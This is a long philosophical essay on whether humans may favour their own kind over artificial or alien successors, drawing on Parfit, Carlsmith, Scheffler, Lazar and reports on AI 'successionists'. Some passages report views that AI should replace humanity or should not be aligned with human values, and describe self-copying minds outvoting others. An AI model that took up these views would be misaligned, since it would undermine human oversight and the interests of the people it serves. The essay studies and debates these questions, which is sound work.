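Panickssery refuses to kill or sterilise her relatives, but so would Shiller, so her refusal doesn't test his proposal. A closer comparison is a couple who could either have a child of their own or raise an artificial child who would be happier. Most people would say the couple may have their own child. If enough couples do, humanity will continue without anyone needing a special loyalty to the species. Shiller would say only that these couples had passed up something better.

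The comparison to family gives much less support to a duty to keep humanity going. Few people think that couples who adopt have betrayed their families, so it is hard to see why people who preferred to raise artificial children would be betraying their species. The artificial children would also have parents who loved them. One reply to Panickssery was that people should meet any successors before accepting them, to find out whether they inspire the kind of joy that a child at play does. If they did, the comparison to family would also be a reason to accept them.

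Others asked Panickssery what she meant by her own "kind", and whether she would object if her grandchildren adopted a human to whom she was hardly related, or a friendly alien. The essay suggests that by "kind" she means a line of descent, whatever it turns into, more than a species. If a computer faithfully simulated her family and all their descendants, living full lives at enormous speed, she might be content for the descendants to come out and repopulate the world, though they could be very strange by then.

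She makes the same point with animals. She considers it acceptable that chimpanzee-like ancestors gradually turned into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be better than humans in every way, but the chimps would still have lost their future to another species' descendants.

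### Does it matter if the change is gradual?

Panickssery accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, and nobody replaces anybody at a particular moment. Pugh and colleagues likewise think partiality gives reasons to resist only a sudden break.

There are good reasons to prefer slow change. Parents can know and love children who differ from them a little, and those children can carry on their work. People can also stop if something goes wrong. But each generation's approval of the next step is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the previous generation helped shape its judgment. A person may come to approve of changes that would have horrified them fifteen years earlier, and their approval doesn't show whether their earlier or later view was right.

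Small changes in values also add up. If each generation kept 95% of the previous generation's values, less than half of the original values would remain after 14 generations, or about 350 years. An artificial successor that shared 60% of our values would be closer to us in values than our own descendants eleven generations from now. Real values can't be measured in percentages, but anyone who objects to artificial successors because they would care about different things should also be worried by gradual change. Someone who objects because of descent can accept distant descendants and reject artificial successors, but must explain why ancestry should matter more than what those beings care about.

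Under Shiller's proposal, the human population could shrink gradually. If it halved in each generation, it would fall from 8 billion to under 8 million in ten generations, and no generation would have to face a catastrophe. But the change from parent to child would be abrupt, because each artificial child would be a new kind of being from the start. Panickssery would presumably count this as replacement, even though it might take 250 years and every parent might agree to it.

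### Successionists and their critics

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He wanted to let digital minds take over, and accused Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled the argument in a book, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. On Singer's definition, Page's accusation was premature, because in 2015 there were no digital minds whose interests Musk could discount.

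Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. Its subject was the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. A researcher at a major AI company said over drinks that he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

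Faggella's argument resembles Shiller's, and it fails if the machines turn out not to be conscious. The researcher instead appealed to a cultural inheritance, which could survive in machines that felt nothing. But few people would be consoled to hear that libraries will outlast us, even though libraries also preserve human writing.

According to Vox, many successionists also think it is wrong to align AI systems with human values. This view is hard to reconcile with Shiller's argument, in which the successors are kind and happy because people carefully made them that way. If nobody shapes their character, we have much less reason to assume their lives will be better than ours.

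Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton also thinks succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. If succession is inevitable, it would make sense to care what the successors are like, as Panickssery accepts. But inevitability doesn't make an outcome good, and people who could still prevent succession have no reason to treat it as inevitable.

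In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit suggests why people who build AI might be drawn to philosophies that treat human obsolescence as progress. They want to be heroes on the right side of history and to believe that the future will be good, but they also fear that their work may be dangerous, and such a philosophy relieves that tension. Shiller blames resistance to replacement on the attachments that also make people favour their own sex or race. Both explanations may be true, but they don't establish which side is right about replacement.

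Religious and secular humanists have answered the successionists differently. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI from May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". A Vox article treats this as an example of a common response that values certain fixed human traits and would use technology to cure disease but not to enhance the species. The article objects that human traits have never been fixed, since even farming changed the shape of our jaws. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology and a committed humanist, calls the belief in fixed traits "the naive version of humanism".

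In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), Vallor also acknowledges that humanists have wrongly thought other living things lack feelings, intelligence or moral standing. She still sees the current contempt for humanity as a symptom of loneliness and failing institutions, not a more enlightened attitude. Humanists who rely on special traits also face the earlier arguments about superhuman moral standing, since successors might have more of those traits.

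In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended what he called "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that humans are entitled to keep control of civilisation because they built it, even if AI systems join the conversation. Hurka's account of shared history would give humans a reason to favour one another, but Ball needs a stronger claim because he thinks AI systems should also recognise human primacy. The newspaper's critic complained that Ball never said why the human life he wanted to protect was so valuable.

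Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to the label. Successionists want to build new minds that displace us, but many other people in Silicon Valley want humans to turn *themselves* into something else, through radical enhancement or by uploading their minds to computers. Torres thinks this would also end our species, and that reports about successionists distract readers from it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. In October 2026 Musk, whom Page had once accused of favouring humans, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. According to Torres, many readers took him to be endorsing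 replacement, although the post doesn't say that humans should disappear.

Torres is right that becoming posthuman and making way for AI are separate proposals that could both end with no biological humans. The difference that matters to Panickssery is that uploaded people would continue a human line of descent. Torres also separates a "replacement view", on which posthumans should take our place, from a "coexistence view", on which humans and posthumans would live side by side. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources. That prediction may be correct, but hoping for coexistence doesn't amount to wanting extinction. The prediction also assumes that posthumans would keep only those who were useful to them, whereas most people care about their grandparents whether or not they are useful.

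## Can several kinds each favour their own and live together?

Humans who decline to be replaced may still have to share a world with other minds, which will probably favour their own kind too. If a human captain may take medicine to the human town because its people are human, an alien captain may do the same for the alien town because its people are alien. The captain's reason is agent-relative, so a human who relies on it has to let everyone else rely on it too.

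The same symmetry applies to how much extra weight each kind may give its own. If humans may count a year of human life as equal to three years of alien life, aliens may do the reverse. Parents at a school sports day accept a similar rule. They all want their own child to win, and they don't think other parents are wrong to cheer for theirs. A human may be sorry to see the alien captain sail away, and may argue or offer payment, but can't claim to have been wronged.

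The parents are only competing for a ribbon, though. When several kinds have medicine to give out, each may end up with less if they all favour their own than if none did.

### How shared partiality can defeat itself

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. The parents can't communicate, and each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Two children live if both parents save their own, but six live if both save the other's, which leaves each parent with three surviving children instead of one.

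Parfit called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" in cases like this. On the definition that Adams (1989) quotes, this means that if everyone succeeds in following the theory, the aims it gives each of them are certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. The parents therefore fail by their own standard as parents, rather than by an impartial standard they never accepted.

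The same thing can happen to species. Suppose humans and aliens have each made one shipment of medicine, and each kind's medicine happens to work better on the other. A shipment gives 3 healthy years to the kind that made it or 5 to the other kind, and neither kind knows what the other will do. Each counts its own kind's years twice (w = 2), so it values its shipment at 3 × 2 = 6 if it keeps it and 5 if it gives it away. The table shows the healthy years each kind would get and how each would rate the outcome.

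| | Aliens keep their medicine | Aliens send it to the humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep their medicine** | Humans get 3, aliens 3. Both rate this 9 | Humans get 8, aliens 0. Humans rate this 16, aliens 8 |
| **Humans send it to the aliens** | Humans get 0, aliens 8. Humans rate this 8, aliens 16 | Humans get 5, aliens 5. Both rate this 15 |

Whatever the aliens do, humans rate the result 1 point higher if they keep their medicine (9 rather than 8 if the aliens keep theirs, and 16 rather than 15 if they don't). The aliens are in the same position. So both keep their medicine and rate the outcome 9, though both would have rated it 15 if neither had kept it.

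The trap depends on how partial the two kinds are. Keeping the medicine looks better to them only when 3w is more than 5, so when w is above 5/3. At w = 1.5, a shipment is worth 4.5 at home and 5 abroad, so both kinds send theirs without needing to discuss it. Two kinds that favour themselves slightly can therefore do as well here as two impartial ones.

Stronger partiality brings the trap back, but both kinds would still benefit from escaping it. Even kinds that gave each other no weight would rather have 5 years than 3. Hatred can remove that benefit. If each kind counted a healthy year in the other's town as a loss as large as the gain from a healthy year at home, both would value keeping the medicine at 3 − 3 = 0 and helping each other at 5 − 5 = 0, so they would have no reason to make a deal.

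Egoists face the same problem, but Parfit didn't think this refuted egoism, because egoism is a theory about what each person has reason to do, and it gives each person the right answer even here. He thought it was a serious objection to a morality, because a morality has to be a theory of how we should *all* act. A partialist might reply that "put humans first" is advice only for humans. But anyone who has defended the captain by appealing to symmetry has already proposed a rule for everyone, aliens included, and in this case the rule leaves both kinds worse off by their own standards.

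Parfit thought that when partiality defeats itself, we should all ideally do what better achieves each of our aims, and that otherwise we may go on as before. He didn't want parents to stop loving their children, even though in his example their love leads to four deaths. He was stricter about governments, which he thought should be able to stop putting their own citizens first when all their citizens would gain. A species deciding where to send medicine is much more like a government than a parent.

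When there are many kinds, restraint makes sense only if enough of them join in. Suppose ten kinds fish the same sea. A kind that fishes freely lands 3 units for itself, while one that holds back leaves 5 more units for all ten to share equally, or half a unit each. Each kind gets 3 units if none hold back and 5 if all do. If seven hold back, they get 3.5 each, which is still more than 3, although the other three get 6.5 each. On Parfit's revised morality, a kind should hold back if it expects at least six others to do so.

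Parfit's argument stops short of impartiality because it covers only cases where everyone gains. If the aliens had nine shipments and the humans had one, the aliens, still at w = 2, would rate keeping every shipment at home at 57 and sending every shipment abroad at 55, so they would prefer the first. They would rate a one-for-one swap higher still, at 63. Parfit's argument supports this swap, but not sending the aliens' other eight shipments abroad, where they would do more good. It also doesn't help pigs, because they have nothing to swap.

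### Promises and trades

The simplest solution is a mutual promise. Parfit noted that if the two parents could talk, ordinary morality would require them to promise to save each other's children, because nothing else would help their own children as much. Humans and aliens could make the same promise about their medicine. But each kind would still rate the outcome one point higher if it broke the promise, so they need some reason to trust each other.

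The temptation to cheat is small enough to deal with. If both kinds left a deposit, a penalty worth a little more than half a healthy year would cancel the gain from cheating. Repeated exchanges would also work if a kind that cheated once never got medicine from the other again. It would gain 1 now and lose 6 in each later exchange, so honesty is the better choice as long as there is always at least a one in seven chance of another exchange. Kinds that gave each other no weight would need a chance of at least three in five. Mildly partial kinds therefore need agreements less often and can keep them more easily.

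People who disagree about morality can also trade with each other. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both make a small sacrifice, and both think the world is better for it. In another example, Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns on gun control. Because their donations would cancel out, they give the money to Oxfam instead. Two kinds that were each spending heavily to get ahead of the other could make a similar bargain.

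Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He includes trade between people who hold the same agent-relative view but put different families first. Species that each favour their own differ in the same way. When neither side will join the other's project, he suggests taking turns, tossing a coin or adding a side payment.

Trust is harder here than when buying groceries. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet when she isn't there, and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. The second belief is especially hard to check, though Ord thinks it is easiest between friends. Two species that had only just met would have very little evidence for either belief. Ord also notes that people with a rigid rule against breaking promises make good partners, while a consequentialist who could cheat undetected might think it right to do so.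 A captain who is partial to humans but never breaks a promise may be a better trading partner than an impartial one who keeps promises only when doing so does the most good.

Moral trade can also go wrong in ways that matter more between kinds:

- *Bad incentives.* Someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A species could likewise take up a practice because its neighbours find it horrible.
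- *Outsiders.* Both parties gain by their own lights, but a third may lose. Humans and aliens could make a deal over a forest without asking anything that lives in it.
- *Starting points.* A party accepts a trade only if it beats what would have happened without one. A kind that has already taken most of the valley bargains from that position.

### Borders, visitors and decent peoples

Nobody can trade medicine until it is settled who owns it. Boundary norms settle this by giving each party a say over its own body, property and territory. In the example, they protect the outcome that both kinds rate 9 by forbidding either one to seize both shipments. Sending medicine abroad still takes a trade or some goodwill.

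Immanuel Kant proposed a minimal set of such norms in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). A stranger who arrives peacefully has a right not to be treated as an enemy. The hosts may turn him away if doing so won't cause his death, and he has no right to stay as a guest without a special agreement. Kant based this right on the fact that the earth is a globe, so people can't spread out for ever and eventually have to tolerate each other. He thought that European traders had abused the right to visit by treating it as a right to conquer, and that China and Japan were wise to restrict them.

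A partial host can easily offer hospitality of this sort, since it can give visitors a low weight and still refuse to send them off to die. But hospitality doesn't cover how neighbours should respond to each other's way of life, which John Rawls discussed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal societies should tolerate "decent" peoples that are neither liberal nor democratic. His example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. It openly favours its own, but it doesn't attack anyone, respects basic human rights, lets other religions worship, and has rulers who consult the groups they govern. Rawls thought liberal peoples should accept such a country as an equal member of international society, not just refrain from punishing it.

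A community of species could work in a similar way, but its members would have to agree on which rights are basic. A right to life, for example, would mean something different to beings who could restore themselves from a backup. The members would also need a reason to keep respecting the arrangement. Rawls distinguished a *modus vivendi*, which each side keeps because it is useful, from an agreement that people keep because they think it right. A modus vivendi may not survive once one side becomes strong enough to do better without it.

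### Carlsmith on niceness

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes a motive that could outlast such a change. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian would have a similar reason to kill everyone, since human bodies produce pleasure very inefficiently. He thinks most people are nicer than this, and not merely because they want something better than paperclips.

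Being nice, in Carlsmith's sense, means giving some weight directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to be killed, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their lives. Niceness also includes treating them with respect, not enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. As a test, Carlsmith suggests that aliens about to create us should have no reason to fear us as people fear Clippy. He doesn't think we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, because some people are sadists.

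Niceness differs from w, which measures only how well lives go. Suppose a human with great power woke up among peaceful aliens who felt no pain and little joy, and who spent everything they had on paperclips. An impartial person who only added up welfare would take over the aliens' factories and make something more enjoyable. Carlsmith thinks it would probably be right to leave the aliens mostly alone. On this view, someone who favours their own kind but respects others' boundaries can be much easier to live with than an impartial person who ignores them.

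Carlsmith calls a wish about what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference", and imagines a group of humans who would attract such wishes. They appeared in the 1960s and are kind, honest and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips, which they keep in neatly stacked boxes in their garages. He thinks liberal societies already know how to treat people like this, because they tolerate stamp collectors, Mormons and people who listen to noise music.

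Then the group becomes dominant. Its members are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and their work makes everyone richer. They come to own most of the economy without breaking a law or cheating anyone, and they will clearly go on respecting other people's rights. Everybody else can live as they like in large, secure back yards, but most of the reachable universe will become paperclips.

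Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from murder or theft, since distant galaxies don't belong to us. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty land rather than being invaded. People may compete for the land, but they can't treat their rivals as invaders just for wanting it.

He admits that niceness and boundaries may not be enough for even a minimally good future. Everyone could respect property and pass laws democratically while love, joy, beauty and even consciousness disappeared, because those who cared about such things had gradually lost out in fair competition. Someone has to care about them and have enough power to keep them going. So a partial person can't rely on niceness and boundaries alone to ensure their own kind's survival. People also have a reason to compete, within the rules, for a share of the future for the sake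 of what they love.

Another weakness of the account is that it treats niceness as a weight, so a large enough benefit from taking over the aliens' factories would outweigh any finite concern for what the aliens want. Carlsmith recognizes that moral rules with exceptions for very high stakes have the same problem, because a galaxy full of pleasure could exceed almost any threshold. Boundary norms are more reliable if people treat them as constraints, though few would keep a constraint whatever the consequences.

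### Unequal power

As one side grows stronger, it has less reason to keep an agreement. If humans could take the aliens' medicine without any risk, they could have both shipments, the outcome they rate 16, without anyone's consent. David Hume considered such a case in 1751, imagining rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist or ever make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice and they could own no property.

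Hume's conclusion follows if justice is only a bargain for mutual advantage. Most people don't believe this about infants or people too ill to bargain, and there is no better reason to believe it about a weak species. But his example does show that a weaker kind depends on the stronger kind's goodness, whereas between kinds of roughly equal power, self-interest and niceness both support the same norms.

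Carlsmith similarly says that only force and ethics make a boundary hold. He still doubts that the practical case for tolerance toward AI systems with different values is hopeless, because there may be important periods when neither humans nor AIs can be sure of winning. A kind that expects to be the stronger one later has less reason to make promises now, but a kind that is unsure has good reason to set a precedent it could accept whether it ends up stronger or weaker.

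In a lecture in October 2024, Carlsmith explained why these periods may be tense. If each agent thinks the future will be worthless unless someone with its own values is in charge, it will see every agent with different values as a threat. He noted that this applies between two humans as well as between a human and a machine. The reasoning is much weaker for people who would be content with a secure share. Someone who wants human music to survive can get most of what they want with one planet, but they couldn't share with anyone if they wanted every planet to be full of it.

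### Beings that can copy themselves

The law-abiding paperclip makers multiply unusually fast, and digital minds might multiply much faster. Suppose one kind begins as 1% of the population and doubles every year while everyone else's numbers stay the same. After seven years it will outnumber the others. If each individual has a vote, its members can then vote to redraw the boundaries without breaking any rule. Niceness has the same problem if it gives equal weight to each individual's wishes, since copying a mind also copies its wishes.

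If each kind had to divide a single share of resources among its members, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest copies divide a vote, its growth would shrink its own members' portions. The burden would fall on the newest copies, however, who never chose to be so numerous. If their portions became too small to live on, a neighbouring kind with any niceness would find it hard to ignore them, and a kind that had limited its numbers would end up supporting one that hadn't. Common limits on copying would prevent this, but they would give outsiders a say over reproduction, which most people consider deeply private.

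Unclaimed resources are another problem, because a rule that gives empty land to whoever settles it first favours the kind that can produce settlers fastest. Carlsmith warned in the same lecture that competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. A kind that gives up music or kindness to grow faster is more likely to claim the land. So an agreement between kinds probably has to divide empty territory in advance, while the slower ones still have something to offer in return.

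### When the neighbours eat their children

Respecting another kind's boundaries is harder when something terrible is happening inside them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, explored this in his 2009 online story *Three Worlds Collide*. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets crystalline aliens whose parents may have a hundred children each and eat all but one or so. The children can think and talk, and they scream as their parents eat them. The practice began when food was scarce, and the aliens could have changed their biology long ago to have fewer children. They kept the practice because they believe that making this sacrifice is what it means to be good. Their word for "good" means "to eat children", and in some of their science fiction, species that don't eat their children are monsters to exterminate.

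In *The Super Happy People*, the third chapter, the crew say they can't accept either leaving these aliens alone or wiping them out. They want to respect the aliens' choices, but the children never chose to be eaten. They also don't know what to do with rescued children who will grow up wanting to eat their own children.

A wish to stop the eating differs from a meddling preference such as a wish to stop someone making paperclips. Carlsmith notes that when liberals interfere behind a boundary, it is often because someone there is violating another boundary, and says in another essay that liberal tolerance has never been "a blank check". Parents may decide a great deal about their children's lives, but they may not torture them, even at home. The boundary around a species or a household matters because of the individuals inside it, so it can't give some of them unlimited power over the rest.

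This distinction settles fewer cases than one might hope, because the parties may disagree about who has a boundary. Humans kill billions of chickens a year and usually regard this as the farmers' business. A visiting species that believed chickens matter morally might see our farms much as Yudkowsky's crew saw the aliens' feasts. If the children's screams give humans a reason to object, the visitors have one too, and humans can't answer them by saying that farming is part of human culture.

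Ecosystems are harder still. A reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth chapter, asked why humans should care about the aliens' children when we don't try to make lions eat vegetables. One answer is that the aliens can understand an objection and lions can't, but that makes no difference to the gazelle. A species that wanted to end predation would have to rebuild every wild place on earth, including places that other kinds loved as they were. Some disputes about land, though, are about taste. If one kind wants its neighbour's desert to stay empty because it looks beautiful from a distance, that is a meddling preference, at least when nothing lives there. Objecting to a new forest there isn't meddling if the forest would send seeds and fires across the border.

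The third species in Yudkowsky's story, the Superhappies, is far more powerful than the other two and can't bear anyone's pain. They propose that all three species change. The child-eaters would eat only children who weren't yet conscious, humans would give up pain and adopt a little of the child-eaters' custom, and the Superhappies would adopt some of the others' values, including human art and humour. One reader objected that this was absurdly one-sided, since the Superhappies' art and jokes would be worth almost nothing to the species that had to give up their identities to get them.

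The proposal asks the three species to compromise on their values, while boundary norms divide territory and let the values differ. On Ord's account of trade, each party has to prefer the result to no deal, and the proposal fails that test because the child-eaters refused. Like the benevolent aliens in Williams's lecture, the Superhappies are trying to improve everyone, but unlike those aliens they offer to change themselves too, which makes the proposal fairer but still not voluntary. Humans might also have tried to buy the children's lives, but people rarely sell what they regard as the whole of goodness, and the child-eaters could always have more children to be paid for.

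### Tolerating other kinds and being glad of them

Tolerance is compatible with wishing that one's neighbours had never existed. Suppose an infertility virus threatens a species of aliens, and humans have the cure. A tolerant human wouldn't have released the virus. A nice human would hand over the cure if the aliens wanted it and giving it required little sacrifice. Someone who *valued* the aliens as a kind would have a further reason to help, and would be sorry if they died out, even if the aliens themselves didn't mind.

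Common arguments for tolerance don't show that variety among minds is valuable. Carlsmith observes that attempts to say what is wrong with racism or sexism usually appeal to something people share, such as common humanity or the capacity to feel. On these arguments, we should look past differences. Someone who values variety among minds thinks the differences themselves make the world better, and that view needs a separate argument.

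Several are available, and some are stronger than others:

- *Mistakes.* If no kind can be sure that it knows what is worth wanting, it is risky for all minds to want the same things. John Stuart Mill welcomed different "experiments of living" among humans on similar grounds. This is a strong reason to keep several kinds going, but it would weaken as we learned more.
- *Usefulness.* Different minds notice and invent different things, and moral trade is possible only between parties who differ. A very useful machine could provide some of this without being anyone.
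- *Particular value.* Cohen's reason for keeping existing valuable things protects the aliens we have met but doesn't favour creating new ones.
- *Variety itself.* Many people think a world with whales, humans and octopuses is better than one with the same amount of happiness in humans alone. It is hard to defend this to someone who disagrees, and it can't apply to every difference, since nobody would create a species of sadists to complete the set.

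Carlsmith describes another reason in an essay about meeting new kinds of mind. He recalls the filmmaker Craig Foster, who dived in a South African kelp forest every day until a wary octopus reached out and touched his hand. Carlsmith wishes people could approach new minds with more of this wonder and gentleness, and less often see them only as tools or rivals. This reason requires someone to meet the new minds, and it suits a partial person well. People who love their families don't usually want a world with nobody else in it, and they enjoy strangers partly because strangers are unfamiliar.

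A kind can favour its own members and still value the survival of other kinds. Suppose a valley could support either human lives worth 10 or the last surviving aliens, whose lives would be worth 15. If humans gave human lives twice the weight (w = 2), they would count 20 against 15 and, given a free choice, take the valley. But if they also counted the loss of the aliens' whole kind as a further loss of more than 5, they would leave the valley to the aliens. Aliens with the same views would leave a valley to the last humans in the reverse case.

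Valuing another kind also does not make it safe to live with. Carlsmith contrasts Foster with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and often said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A fence would not have seriously harmed the bears, and Treadwell could have used one without loving them any less.

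## Does partiality permit or require force against other kinds?

Treadwell's fence would have kept the bears out without hurting them. People who put their own kind first may want to do much more than that to outsiders. Suppose the captain can gain 10 healthy years for humans, and the aliens will go without 25 as a result. This could come about in three ways:

- *Declining to help.* The captain has a cargo that nobody else has a claim to, and takes it to the human town.
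- *Competing.* Some medicine is drifting at sea. The captain outsails an alien ship, picks it up and takes it home.
- *Harming.* The captain breaks into the aliens' pharmacy and steals medicine they have already paid for.

The simple formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, and at w = 3 it favours all three. Partialists must either explain why the burglary is so much harder to defend than the other two or accept that loyalty to humanity permits robbery.

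### Scheffler's prerogative and Kagan's uncle

Consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever has the best results overall, with everyone's interests counting equally. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) proposes a less demanding view with an agent-centred prerogative, which lets people count their own interests up to M times as heavily as anyone else's. They may do what they prefer unless a better alternative would spare others a loss more than M times as large as the one they would bear themselves. M is only an upper limit on the weight they may give their own interests, so they may also choose to make the sacrifice.

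Suppose M is 10, and you would lose 2 by saving a stranger from a loss of 15. You may count your own loss as 20, which is more than 15, so you may refuse. If the stranger stood to lose 25, you would have to help.

Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, objected that this calculation ignores who causes the loss. If you may let a stranger lose 15 to save yourself 2, you may also *impose* that loss on the stranger to save yourself the same amount. Most of us think we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough that we may keep the money, it also seems large enough that we may kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. If M were small enough to rule out the murder, we would also have to pay to save the stranger.

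Scheffler was writing about a person's own interests, including their projects and commitments, but the same problem arises if a whole kind gets the extra weight. At w = 10, humans could take 15 healthy years from the aliens to avoid losing 2 of their own. If the aliens then did the same to the humans, each kind would have saved 2 years and lost 15.

In an essay he added to a later edition of the book, Scheffler replies that giving up $10,000 in savings is a bigger sacrifice than forgoing a $10,000 inheritance gained by murder. The murderer's inheritance comes with horror, shame and the risk of prison, while someone who keeps their savings suffers a few pangs of guilt at most. People also tend to mind giving up what they have more than going without something they never had. So a prerogative that lets us keep our savings might not let us kill for an inheritance.

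The obvious worry is that this rewards psychopaths, who can kill without horror. Scheffler answers that some of the penalties aren't psychological, and that a lack of qualms doesn't show that killing is in the killer's interest. This reply is weaker when applied to killing between species, because a soldier who kills aliens for humanity's sake may be celebrated at home, and there may be no court with power over both species.

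Scheffler's other reply is about what would happen if everyone behaved this way. A world where people seldom spend large sums on saving strangers is far from ideal, but one where they routinely kill for their own projects would be close to Hobbes's war of all against all. So even if agents may give their own interests extra weight, there may be a good case for a flat rule against harming others for one's own ends. This reply works much better for species, as the exchange of raids shows. But Scheffler admits that no single killing has such terrible consequences. A species that was sure nobody would retaliate or copy it would need some other reason to obey the rule.

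He also suggests building the rule into the prerogative. Under this "no-harm" version, people may favour their own interests only if they don't harm others in the process. Scheffler thinks rules against harming are easier to teach and follow than duties to prevent harm, and fit our ordinary ideas of responsibility better. If we extend his proposal to kinds, the captain may sail to the human town but may not rob the pharmacy.

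### Why add a constraint against harm?

Even the no-harm version permits harm that produces the best result overall, and only a constraint would rule out such harm. That version would let someone kill one person to save five, and let Williams's fair-minded aliens abolish humanity if that really would make the universe better.

Scheffler finds constraints appealing but puzzling. If killing is so objectionable, why is it wrong to kill one person when that is the only way to prevent five other killings? He doesn't think it is enough to answer that a morality without constraints would be awful, because that shows how much we want constraints but doesn't explain them.

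Many philosophers would look for the explanation in the victim's rights. In *From Rights to Prerogatives*, Muñoz considers whether rights also explain why we needn't harm ourselves for the general good. He argues that familiar rights can't do this, and that it would take much stranger rights, which people hold against themselves and can waive. If so, prerogatives are much harder to extend to a species than constraints are. An alien's right not to be robbed is a familiar kind of right, even if its holder is unfamiliar. A right against oneself might protect a person's own life and savings, but it is hard to see how it could allow that person to put eight billion other people first.

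Thomas Pogge proposes a simpler limit on partiality in *The bounds of nationalism* (Pogge 1996). He argues that the priority people may give their own state, culture and compatriots is limited in scope. On his view, special ties can increase what we owe our own without reducing what we owe outsiders. A mother may owe her son years of care that she owes no other child, but when she drives past a school, she owes every child the same caution.

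Outsiders can still lose out when there isn't enough help for everyone, as in the example of the captain with a single cargo. Duties not to harm seldom have this problem, since there is no limit to how many towns the captain can refrain from robbing. Pogge's claim is therefore more secure for harm than for help. The difficult cases arise when people can save their own only by harming someone else.

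### Lazar's meteors

Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that duties to the people closest to us can sometimes outweigh even the duty not to kill. He asks what a woman (call her Anna) should do in three cases:

- *Five strangers.* A meteor is about to kill five people. Anna can divert it with a missile, but it will then kill a sixth.
- *Two meteors.* One is heading for five strangers and the other for Anna's daughter. She has one missile, and whichever meteor she diverts will land in an empty field.
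- *One meteor.* It is heading for her daughter. If Anna diverts it, it will kill a stranger.

Lazar thinks Anna should save the five strangers in the first case and her daughter in the second. If saving her daughter matters more than saving five people, and saving five people matters more than not killing one, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing one. So Anna should divert the single meteor.

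He illustrates this with invented numbers. The reason not to kill a stranger weighs 1,000, made up of 100 for the stranger's interests and 900 for the wrong of killing. The reason to save a stranger weighs 100 + 110 = 210, so the reasons to save five strangers add up to 1,050. Anna's reason to save her daughter weighs 1,100, made up of 200 for the daughter's interests, which count double for her mother, and 900 because abandoning her would betray their relationship.

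Lazar says this goes against the orthodox view, and he lists Pogge among those who hold it. He limits his conclusion to good relationships between lovers, parents and children, friends, and comrades in arms, and leaves duties to compatriots for another occasion. The death must also be a side effect that does the rescuer no good, so Anna may not kill a stranger for his organs, even to save her daughter's life. People have no duty to shield a friend from a punishment the friend deserves. A bond also cannot give people such reasons if they formed it by doing evil together, as the members of a Nazi police battalion did while murdering Polish Jews.

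One objection is that being permitted to choose B over A, and C over B, doesn't always make it permissible to choose C over A. Lazar discusses a version of an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm. A woman may miss an appointment to save a drowning child at great risk to herself. She may also hit golf balls instead of taking that risk. But she may not miss the appointment to hit golf balls. Lazar replies that the danger, not the golf, excuses her from the rescue, and keeping the appointment isn't dangerous. In Anna's case, the same thing, her daughter's life, is at stake in both of the last two choices. This is a good reply, though it is most convincing to readers who agree that Anna *must* save her daughter rather than the five, and Lazar admits he has no conclusive argument for that.

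In *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, McMahan objects that Anna only redirects a danger that already exists. He thinks it would be wrong for her to stop the meteor by setting off a bomb that would kill a bystander, even if this were the only way to save her child. Soldiers nearly always create new dangers, and they usually mean to hit the people they kill, so he concludes that the meteor case has little bearing on war. He also thinks that only the most significant ties could justify killing a bystander, and that a person may not do it to save a neighbour.

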